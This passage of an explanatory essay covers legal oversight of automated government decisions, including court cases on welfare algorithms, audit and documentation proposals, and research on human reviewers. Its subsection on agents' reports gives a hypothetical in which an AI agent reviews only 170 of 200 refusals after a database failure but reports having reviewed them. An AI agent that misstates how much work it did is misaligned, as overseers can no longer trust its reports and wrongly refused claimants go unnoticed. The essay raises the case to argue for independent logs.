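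Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules. Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The state had argued that appeals would correct wrongful refusals, but it conceded that the appeal process was too narrow and should admit new evidence. Twala thought even a wider appeal would come too late for many people. He found the database and bank checks unreasonable and struck them down, and he ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices as well. He removed the bar on new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the regulation.

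His order allows people to apply in person, but the regulation still requires them to appeal on the electronic platform. Someone who goes to an office because she has no phone or computer would have to go online to contest the decision.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the organisations' figures of a 33% error rate in the database checks and a 99% rejection rate on appeal. A high rejection rate is little evidence that the first decisions were correct when the appeal tribunal can consider only the information the program has already used.

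At the hearing, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as Twala ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that one judge asked whether "people without the means to even buy a cellphone" should have to apply online. The court had not ruled by 25 November, when social development officials told parliament they could not finalise a broader income-support policy without its judgment (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026).

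### Does the decider have to be human?

The European and British rules both assume that a human should hear complaints about software. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questions this assumption in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). (He is not the Samiul Huq who wrote about *Tameside*.) He considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: humans might be more accurate, people might need a human in order to take part and receive reasons, the state might owe each person individual reasoning that a machine can't provide, and machine decisions might harm society more widely. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

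A good model may make fewer mistakes than officials do, so some people who insisted on a human would end up worse off. On participation, many officials already decide from papers without meeting anyone, and a program can also accept new evidence. Officials' reasoning, like a model's, is often hidden. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A model is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. For example, of 100 claims it rates as 10% likely to be fraudulent, about ten are.

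Huq's right would help with errors that affect large numbers of people, because a court could order tests of the whole system. It would do less for one person in unusual circumstances. A model can be right about 10% of a group while Ms Novak still has no way to show that she isn't in that 10%. The right therefore works best alongside a way to correct individual decisions. Huq challenges supporters of human review to show why a person must make those corrections.

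One argument for a human decider appeals to dignity. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that applying a rule to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a dangerous animal or a derelict house, because a person has a point of view that the decider must take seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make the more political argument that, in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. Unlike a program, a tribunal judge could one day lose a job and claim a benefit, and can imagine being refused.

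Sceptics can reply that many officials show little sympathy for claimants, and that people may care more about getting a correct and careful decision than about who makes it. Some evidence supports them. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) asked Americans to rate the fairness of imagined legal proceedings before human and AI judges. People thought human judges were fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision they could understand. Much of the preference seemed to come from a belief that a human would be more accurate and thorough. However, the experiments measured what people think is fair, and someone can be treated without dignity and not object to it.

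The dignity argument is persuasive for decisions that involve judging a person's conduct or circumstances, such as whether she had a good reason for missing an appointment. It is weaker for a duplicated wage report, which Ms Novak would probably be happy for a computer to correct in seconds. Answerability is a separate reason to want a human, because it requires someone who can explain the refusal under questioning and face consequences for it. If a second program rejects her challenge to the first one's decision, nobody has yet answered to her for it.

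These arguments support giving a human hearing to anyone who wants one more than they support banning software from making the first decision. The office could let the program approve claims and correct obvious errors by itself. A person who disputes a refusal could then see an official who has the time and authority to overrule the program.

### The people who never appeal

Even a very good hearing helps only those who ask for it. Suppose that in the benefits-office case one refused person in ten appeals, whether or not the refusal was right, and that the tribunal always reaches the correct result. The appeals from one day's refusals would then look like this:

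| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals that reach the tribunal | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appeals | 9 | 45 |
| Correct refusals that people appeal | 19 | 15 |
| Total appeals | 20 | 20 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 5% | 25% |

After the update, the tribunal corrects all five mistakes it sees each day, but the other 45 people get nothing, which adds up to 900 people over 20 working days. The number of appeals doesn't rise, so a busy manager may not notice anything. The success rate of appeals rises sharply, which would be a useful warning if somebody tracked it and the tribunal decided cases quickly. But the office can choose a more reassuring figure, just as the opposing sides in *Mathews* could choose figures that suited them. It can truthfully announce that tribunals overturn only 2.5% of its refusals, even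 though a quarter of those refusals are wrong.

People who are wrongly refused a benefit may not appeal at the same rate as people who are correctly refused. Some who are entitled to the money will assume that the computer must be right, while others will be ill, ashamed or unable to take a day off work. Appealing may be hardest for the people who most need the benefit.

Some people have no decision to appeal because they can't complete the application. Campaigners in South Africa estimate that about 14% of those eligible for the SRD grant lack internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). People who are overpaid have no reason to complain, at least until the office demands the money back.

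Winning an individual appeal may also leave the fault in place. A tribunal can order the office to pay Ms Novak, but it usually has no power to order a change to the program, which will keep counting other people's wage reports twice. The office could even pay each of the five before the hearing, so that no tribunal ever has to say what went wrong. Those payments would be lawful, and Ms Novak would be right to accept hers.

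Organisations can sometimes bring challenges that individuals can't. The Uber complaint covered 171 drivers, whose cases together suggested a pattern that one suspended driver would have struggled to prove. The two South African organisations sued in the public interest and could challenge the rules for everyone. But such cases take years and depend on a group having the money and lawyers to bring them.

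A legislature could make the office responsible for finding the other 45. When a tribunal or a member of staff overturns an automated refusal, the director would have to find out whether the same fault affected other people, and reopen their claims without waiting for them to appeal. An outside inspector could check the director's list and order payment for anyone left out. Ms Novak's payslip would then lead to corrections for everyone whose wages the program had counted twice, if the office had kept the records needed to find them.

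## Records and audits that open a system to outside scrutiny

A tribunal that hears Ms Novak's appeal sees only her file. To find the other people the office has wrongly refused, somebody has to examine the program itself. In the Netherlands, even a court found that it couldn't. The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The system linked files from several public bodies, covering up to 17 categories of data, and compared them with a risk model. If someone's score was high enough and an analyst agreed, the labour inspectorate filed a risk report, which could lead to an investigation.

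Several civil society groups and two individuals challenged the legislation behind SyRI before The Hague District Court (2020). They described SyRI as mass profiling by self-learning software. The government replied that SyRI only compared existing facts, using a simple decision tree. But it refused to disclose the risk model because people could then change their behaviour to escape detection. The judges concluded they could not tell whether the government's description was correct. They learned that each risk indicator earned points, that rarer indicators earned more, and that the system dropped anyone who scored below a cut-off. But the government gave only a few examples of indicators and no evidence of how it had validated them.

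The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link files, and they did not rule out risk profiles altogether. They struck down the legislation because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. The government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas, and outsiders could not check whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. No one independent assessed a project before it began. An advisory group reviewed projects, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice wasn't binding. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

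### What a single file leaves out

The challenge had to target the legislation because individual cases would have revealed little. The government had no duty to tell people it had filed a risk report about them, so most had nothing to contest. Someone who was investigated and cleared would still not have known whether the model was usually right.

The same problem arises even when people do receive a decision. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, describes MiDAS, a program that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It treated any discrepancy in a person's data as evidence of fraud and automatically found against them. Between 2013 and 2015 it falsely accused more than 40,000 people, with an error rate of 93%. An official reading a single file would have seen a real discrepancy and a finding that might have been correct, so the error rate became visible only when someone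 reviewed many files together. The agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review only in a 2017 settlement.

In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) write that a court ruling against the British government can't deal with systemic faults in the technology behind a decision. They think the main danger is that nobody notices the illegality, which they call "the harm that is ignorance about harm". Campaigners had identified at least 55 automated systems in British government, but the public could not identify the developers of 29 of them, so an outsider who wanted to know how one of those 29 worked would not know which company to ask.

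A system's records can show what a case file can't, such as when an error began. Ms Novak's file contains two wage reports from Harbour Cleaning. A log of changes to the program would show the date of the update after which it began counting both original and corrected reports. The office could then search every claim since that date for two reports from the same employer, and reopen the ones it had refused.

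### Making government readable to outsiders

An automated system is legible to the degree that overseers and affected people can understand what it did, why, and who is responsible for it. The political scientist James Scott made the word "legibility" famous in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), but with nearly the opposite meaning. He used it for how states make their populations easier to understand, for instance by giving everyone a surname and mapping the land. SyRI made Dutch residents highly legible in Scott's sense, while they could see almost nothing of the system.

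The law professor Nicholas Caputo calls the reverse of Scott's idea "scrutability", meaning how well outsiders can understand the government. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) distinguishes understanding a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. Concentrating power in the president, as the US Supreme Court did in *Slaughter*, may help voters know who is responsible, but it doesn't help anyone understand why an agency refused a claim.

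Caputo's history of American administrative law focuses on what he calls the capability-accountability trap. Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and voters then struggle to judge what the experts do. Justice John Paul Stevens said of one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Judges had the same difficulty much earlier, after Congress created a commission to regulate the railways in 1887. They soon found they could not work out for themselves whether a freight rate was reasonable, so they checked whether the commission had followed a fair procedure and had evidence for its conclusions.

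Procedures kept agencies within the law, but they accumulated. In Caputo's example, a recent change to the limit on fine particles in the air, changing one number took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. He thinks the Supreme Court is right that government has become hard to understand, but that its remedy of cutting back expert agencies makes them less capable. AI might help by making government easier to understand. A legislator's assistant could ask a language model which assumptions an agency's cost estimate depends on, and get an answer that cites the relevant pages.

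That would be of little use if nobody could check the AI systems inside the agency. Caputo therefore proposes a "Model and System Dossier", a file an agency would have to keep on any AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The table applies his list to the benefits office.

| Part of the dossier | What the agency records | What the benefits office would enter |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and role | The system's purpose, whether it advises or decides, and how often staff depart from it | The program refuses claims without a staff check |
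| Data | Where the data come from, and known gaps | Employers' wage reports, including corrections |
| Performance | Error rates, including differences between groups | Ten wrong refusals a day before the update |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail, and faults left unfixed | Test claims with late, duplicated and corrected wage reports |
| Monitoring | How staff will notice a decline, and what result triggers a review | A daily check of a sample of refusals |
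| Explanations | What staff can reconstruct about one decision, and how reliable it is | The payments and regulation behind each refusal |
| Change log | Each update and the reason for it | The new treatment of corrected reports |
| Governance | Who owns the system and who may change it | The name of the official who approved the update |
| Supplier terms | Audit rights, secrecy clauses and the ability to switch supplier | Whether the supplier may install updates by itself |

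Agencies would write a longer dossier for a system that refuses benefits than for one that sorts the post. Caputo's main legal change would make the dossier part of the administrative record, the file a court uses to review an agency's action. Ms Novak's lawyer could then argue that the office had acted unlawfully because, for example, its tests were inadequate or it had ignored a known fault. The lawyer couldn't base such an argument on the OMB memorandum described earlier, because OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

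### When an update changes the rule

Citron objected that software can change a rule without the public comment that American law normally requires, and every update to a model raises the same problem. Requiring consultation on every update would be unworkable, so Caputo proposes extra steps only for a "material" change. To decide whether a change is material, he would look at whether it alters the model's results, the factors behind them, their effect on different groups, or the model's basic structure. After a material change, the agency would have to revise the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effect. These steps are less than full consultation, but he argues that an update that in practice alters the legal standard amends the rule and must go through the normal amendment process.

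In the benefits-office case, the updated program began to count corrected wage reports as extra income, which changed the factors behind its decisions. The update also affected some groups more than others, since it could hurt only people whose employers correct their reports, perhaps mostly those with irregular hours. The change is therefore material on Caputo's test, even though the program's structure and the most obvious figure, the total number of refusals, stayed the same.

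A better measure would be the number of people whose outcome changes. Suppose the office had run both versions on the same 2,000 claims before installing the update. Forty people who qualify would have gone from payment to refusal. For total refusals to stay at 200, another 40 who don't qualify must have gone from refusal to payment. The office would have found at least 80 changed outcomes, or 4% of all claims. It would also have learned that the update had a second fault, because counting wages twice can't explain why anyone was newly paid.

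Public notice would have made little sense here, because the change was a bug the office didn't know about and regulation 12 stayed the same. Caputo's test is more useful in this case as a reason to compare versions before release, with notice and comment kept for deliberate changes.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a new impact assessment after a significant modification but not after, for example, a security patch or a move to different servers. Sorting updates by type is quick, but a supplier could deliver a harmful change inside a routine patch. Caputo's test is based on an update's effects, so it would catch that change if somebody ran the comparison.

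The office also needs a check after release, because test claims won't include everything that real people send in. Suppose staff re-examine 20 randomly chosen refusals a day and investigate whenever at least four are wrong. Before the update, this would cause a false alarm on about one day in 100. After the update, it would have a nearly 80% chance of revealing the fault on the first day and about a 95% chance within two days. These figures assume staff recognise a wrong refusal when they see one.

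### What a court can trust

Caputo wants judges to reward agencies that do this work. Under his "deference to audit", a court would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored the system, kept the dossier up to date and had someone independent verify that the system met the required standard. It would not ask whether the model's reasoning was correct, which few judges could assess. If the agency had done all this, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

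Much then depends on who does the auditing. Caputo suggests combining audit units inside agencies, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and a central body to review the systems with the greatest impact. He admits that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the people they audit. The central body might sit in the Office of Management and Budget, which answers to the president and is under orders to speed up the use of AI. Inspectors general are more detached, but President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The GAO seems best placed to publish an unwelcome result, although Caputo notes that it would need more technical staff.

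An honest auditor can also be wrong. Suppose one had checked the total number of refusals by the benefits office after the update, found it steady and certified the program. A judge would see a complete dossier and an independent certificate, and would start by presuming that the program was sound. Ms Novak could show that the program had made a mistake in her case, but the office would answer that every system makes mistakes. To prove a general flaw, she'd need other people's files or a chance to run the program herself.

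Courts could reduce this danger by deferring only to audits that a challenger's expert can repeat, under a confidentiality order if necessary. They could also compare the audit with evidence the auditor didn't produce. In the benefits-office case, a tribunal would uphold 25% of appeals after the update, up from 5%, and that rise should be enough to end the presumption until the office explained it. In Britain, public authorities facing judicial review must already disclose the relevant facts to the court, even if these hurt their case. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards suggest that this duty of candour could include an audit of the software and its data.

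The harder objection is that agencies may learn to produce dossiers instead of understanding their systems. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argued that procedural requirements can partly compensate when overseers don't understand a decision-maker. In the later article he complains that such requirements encourage agencies to create a paper trail that will survive in court, so he has to explain why the dossier wouldn't just add to the paperwork. He answers that an office can design an audit once and reuse it for thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight could grow more slowly than the complexity of the system. By his own test, the proposal fails if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the models.

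A cheap audit can still be useless, so cost doesn't settle the whole objection. A better test is whether an outsider can use the dossier to discover something the agency didn't already know. An inspector could plant a few faults in a copy of the program and see whether the office's tests find them.

### Can existing law absorb this?

Two American articles disagree sharply about how much the law has to change. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that machine learning can fit within existing administrative law if agencies use it responsibly. To train a model, an agency must state precisely what it should predict or optimise, and this statement is often clearer than the instructions the agency gives its staff. Judges have long accepted agencies' use of complicated instruments and statistics. Under the *Mathews* test for due process, an agency's case is also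 stronger if its model makes fewer mistakes than officials do.

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron reply in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that this approach misses a deeper problem. Legislatures give agencies wide powers because agencies have expertise and can adapt to new conditions. If an agency buys a system that its own staff can't explain or adjust, it gives up the qualities that justified those powers. Calo and Citron would still have agencies adopt technology, but only where it strengthens those qualities. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, agrees that accuracy is not enough. He argues that people also need to recognise the authority behind a decision as rightful, so governments should publish the rules and a stable log of changes, and give people an impartial review.

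Calo and Citron's argument is weaker for simple benefits than for decisions that need professional judgement. Legislatures set up benefits offices because there are too many claims for anyone else to handle, not because clerks have rare insight into wage reports. A program can handle that many claims too. The argument is much stronger for cases like Houston's teacher ratings, which the school district used without checking the supplier's results.

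Like Coglianese and Lehr, Caputo thinks judges can adapt the tools they have. But by asking agencies to earn deference through audits, he accepts that an agency can't claim respect for expertise it no longer applies. An audit doesn't replace expertise, though. Nobody in the benefits office will think to test for corrected wage reports without knowing that employers correct them. If the office dismisses its experienced clerks after automating their work, its tests will probably get worse.

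### Duties already in force

Canada, the United States and Britain already require agencies to document some of their systems. Their rules require less than Caputo's dossier would, but experience with them offers early evidence of whether agencies comply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment before they start using a system, and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024) assigns this duty to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official named by the department's head. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires public bodies to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts directly with the public.

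| | Canada | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The senior official in charge of the programme | The agency, with a named person accepting the risk | The department or public body that uses the tool |
| What others can check | A published impact assessment | For high-impact uses, tests, an impact assessment, monitoring and appeals | A published record of how the tool works, its risks and human oversight |
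| Who checks | The Treasury Board Secretariat and any interested reader | A reviewer inside the agency, and OMB | The Government Digital Service and any interested reader |
| What follows a breach | Whatever lawful measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate, with no fixed penalty | The agency must stop using the system unless it has a waiver | No set penalty |

Canada's directive has been in force since April 2019, but it covers only systems that departments built or bought after April 2020, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. By August 2024, departments had published 22 assessments (World Privacy Forum, 2024). Nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department (World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*). Immigration officials may use more automation, or they may report it more conscientiously. Without a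 complete list of systems, nobody can tell how many assessments are missing.

As written, the American rules have the strictest consequence. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.

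Other entries were late or incomplete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration and other law enforcement agents use to identify people from photos of their faces. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for two of its uses. NASA's spokesperson said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but the inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

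Some agencies avoided the duty by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy stopped listing two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. Those decisions may well have been right, since a general office assistant seldom determines anyone's rights. But an agency that can reclassify its own systems just before a deadline has an easy way to comply. Formal waivers were rarer. FedScoop found one in use, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the Department of Energy didn't class that tool as high-impact.

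Britain's figures are harder to interpret. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), an official blog post, announced 26 new records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies in May 2025. Six months later, a minister told Parliament that the standard had been mandatory for all departments and their associated public bodies since February 2024, and that they had published "over 36" records (Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025)). The page *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* later gave a total of 125. It states that departments met a target to publish records of all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, but that target excluded their associated public bodies. In February 2026 the government was still describing a "phased mandatory rollout" (Parallel Parliament's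 *Government Departments* (2026)).

Even the total of 125 records is a poor measure of accountability, because the systems differ in how much they affect people. One record describes the supercomputer behind the weather forecast, while another describes a tool that helps inspectors choose which garages to visit. The second has a more direct effect on the people it selects. Suppliers must provide enough information for a record, but commercially sensitive details can be exempt. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but a year later researchers found that many were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026)).

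All three governments have been better at requiring documents than at acting when they are missing. A claimant can't go to court to enforce the American memorandum. Canada's Treasury Board can take measures against a department that breaks the directive, but neither the Canadian nor the British rules set a fixed penalty for publishing nothing. Caputo's most valuable suggestion may therefore be to put the dossier before a court, since an agency that risks losing a case has a reason to keep its dossier accurate.

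### An agent's report of its own work

AI agents create a new temptation to let the system write the records. An agent can finish a task and produce a tidy summary in seconds, and a busy official may file the summary as evidence of what happened. But the summary, like a model's explanation of a decision, may leave out something important.

Caputo would test a model's explanation by checking each citation against the agency's record and looking at how the system treats similar cases. An agent's report of its own work needs the same kind of check, against a record the agent didn't write.

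Suppose the benefits office asks an agent to compare the day's 200 refusals with employers' payroll records, and the payroll database fails to respond for 30 of them. The agent reports that it has reviewed the refusals and found 43 mistakes. That may be true, but a manager would assume it had checked all 200. A log kept by the database would show 170 successful searches and 30 failures, whatever the agent wrote. The office should therefore collect its logs from the systems the agent uses, and store them where neither the agent nor the team running it can alter them.

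Between 2000 and 2014, British sub-postmasters were prosecuted for theft, fraud and false accounting over shortfalls that existed only because of faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Ng gives the number wrongly prosecuted as 736. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters who had only Horizon's figures had little evidence to challenge them with. Horizon was ordinary software and, unlike an agent, didn't compose its own account of its work.

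Independent logs have limits too. They record what an agent opened, changed and sent, but not why, and a large office will produce far more entries than anyone can read. They also contain personal data, so the office can't simply publish them. An outside auditor with direct access could draw a random sample of cases and compare the log, the agent's report and the decision in each. The UAE's planned "control tower" is supposed to log every federal agent's actions. Those logs would be a good source for such an audit if someone outside the government could choose the sample.

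## Whether a human reviewer keeps a system answerable

An auditor who samples cases may not find a fault until weeks after it began. Most governments also rely on a quicker safeguard, an official who looks at the system's output before it affects anyone. Canada's directive, Sohlberg's opinion in the Ramat Gan case and the European and British limits on solely automated decisions are all based on the assumption that a decision is safer when a person takes part.

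Legislators seldom spell out the argument behind these rules. The argument is that a person reviews the system's output, can recognise a mistake in it and is free to depart from it, so the decision remains a human one and somebody can answer for it.

The premises are claims about how people behave at work, so researchers can test them. If they are false, the conclusion fails. A clerk who signs a refusal without being able to tell whether it is right can't justify the decision to Ms Novak or to a tribunal. Lawyers therefore often ask for meaningful human involvement, which is review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

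### The case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) built on earlier criticism of superficial human review and collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined that word precisely, but they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh other information.

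Green first objects that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably review a system's output. One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. A reviewer may approve a refusal even though a payslip in the file contradicts it, or miss a problem because the system raised no alert. When police in London tried out live facial recognition, officers judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was plainly wrong.

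People also reject good advice. Green cites research finding that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. The judges' discretion also added its own bias, because they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

His second, political objection is that a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool, because the agency can tell critics that an official always makes the final decision. The Wisconsin judges who heard Loomis's appeal accepted COMPAS partly because sentencing judges kept their discretion. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can also blame the official who signed the decision.

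Green would require agencies to justify a system in writing before they adopt it, by showing that an algorithm suits the decision and giving evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Most agencies now promise human review first and study it later, if at all.

His evidence is more damaging for some decisions than for others. A judge considering whether a defendant will reoffend can't look up the correct answer. If the judge orders detention, nobody finds out what would have happened after release, and the judge may have had reasons that the score didn't measure. But when the program counts a wage report twice, the evidence of the mistake is in the file. Reviewers should do better with errors like that if they open the file and know what to look for.

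### Trusting the system too much or too little

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) studied public-sector decisions in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants had to choose which teacher would lose a contract after seeing a prediction about the teachers' performance. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

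That result suggests that these participants gave a computer's advice no special authority, but it is only partly reassuring, because people can also defer too much to human experts. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from a computer or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials might become less alert as the scandal gets less attention.

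*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a more recent randomised trial, shows both kinds of mistake in the same people. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits that help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travel to a doctor. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set in advance how many suggestions were wrong.

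Without a chatbot, caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. A chatbot that was right between 53% and 73% of the time raised their score by 8 percentage points, and one that was right at least 96% of the time raised it by 27 points.

The average doesn't show how caseworkers did when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers looked separately at 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen wrong suggestions. The control group got 38% of these right, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points. The effect was greatest on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. A client could therefore get worse advice because of a tool that improves the service overall, and the organisation's annual figures would show only the improvement.

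The caseworkers also ignored correct suggestions. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%. The caseworkers had little sense of how good their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their impression of it was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and they agreed with better chatbots about as often as with worse ones. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

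These results probably understate what a benefits official could do. The caseworkers advise clients on a dozen or more programmes and don't decide claims. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and the caseworkers typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. An official who specialises in one benefit and has the file open should notice more. But Gosciak and colleagues found that the caseworkers couldn't tell a good system from a bad one. Officials may have the same problem, and if so they wouldn't know when to slow down.

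*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges making real decisions followed the recommendations of a pre-trial risk score 70% of the time. It also cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. An override rate of 30% could therefore reflect skilled review or prejudice, and telling which requires other evidence.

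Evidence on human review from working officials is still scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI at work. Legislators who rely on human review therefore have little proof that it works in a real office, and sceptics are extrapolating partly from laboratory experiments.

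### When reviewers did catch the mistakes

One of the best natural tests of human review came from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and a program scores how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault made the program show some wrong scores. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

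The staff didn't know about the fault, so they can't have been told which scores to ignore. They had their own information from the call and the family's records, which probably mattered more than any general scepticism about computers. A clerk who sees only the program's conclusion has nothing to compare it with.

Earlier research that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises suggests that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely more on a system. People are less prone to automation bias when they know they may have to justify a decision to others. Answerability therefore seems both to depend on review and to improve it. A manager could apply this finding with little extra work by asking reviewers to explain a few randomly chosen decisions each week, including some in which they agreed with the program. If reviewers have to write explanations only when they reverse the program's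 decision, they can save time by agreeing with it.

AI can also support a reviewer without deciding the case first. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking debt claims in which the creditor asks to win because the other side hasn't responded. The reviewer must confirm, among other things, that the person agreed to the debt and that documents show the company suing now owns it. The tool assessed each requirement and cited the case documents. People who used it were 6.0% more accurate on average and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The time savings were less certain for the agreement and ownership requirements, which may take more careful reading.

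This arrangement suits a benefits office better than a bare recommendation to refuse. With a citation, the reviewer can open the page where the answer should be and check whether it is there. Ms Novak's reviewer would need links to both wage reports from Harbour Cleaning, because the program calculated its total of €1,820 correctly but from the wrong inputs.

### The Austrian jobcentre score

Austria's courts had to decide whether an adviser's power to override a computer's score was enough to satisfy the law. The public employment service, AMS, developed a program called AMAS to estimate each unemployed person's chances of finding work. It sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects, and AMS planned to spend the most on the middle group. Advisers would have the final say on each person's group and on help such as an expensive training course.

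AMS planned to introduce the program nationwide at the beginning of 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020 because it considered that the program involved prohibited automated decisions and lacked a proper legal basis. That December the Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS. The court treated the program as assistance because instructions and training were supposed to stop advisers from accepting its result without question.

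The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, overturned that judgment two weeks after the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores. It held that the program's score could count as a decision even though advisers had the final say. The bank in *SCHUFA* also had the final say on the loan, but the credit score counted as a decision because the bank relied on it so heavily. The judges warned against a "purely formal" separation between the program's result and the decision it shapes. Advisers' training might be evidence that they didn't rely exclusively on AMAS, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it.

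Asking whether a score decisively guides the later decision is a better test than asking who signed it, because the score's effect is a question of fact that can be settled with evidence. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) has since repeated this test in another case, which concerned a profile.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court's reason was that advisers had full authority to depart from the recommendation on the basis of additional information. The safeguards went well beyond the right to override a recommendation. NEGZ's *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung*, a German presentation on public-sector AI, lists a compulsory conversation with each client, in which the adviser had to discuss the score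 and record any disagreement. Advisers were trained on bias and had to treat the score as a second opinion. Clients could turn to an ombuds office, and managers were to look for advisers who routinely adopted the scores.

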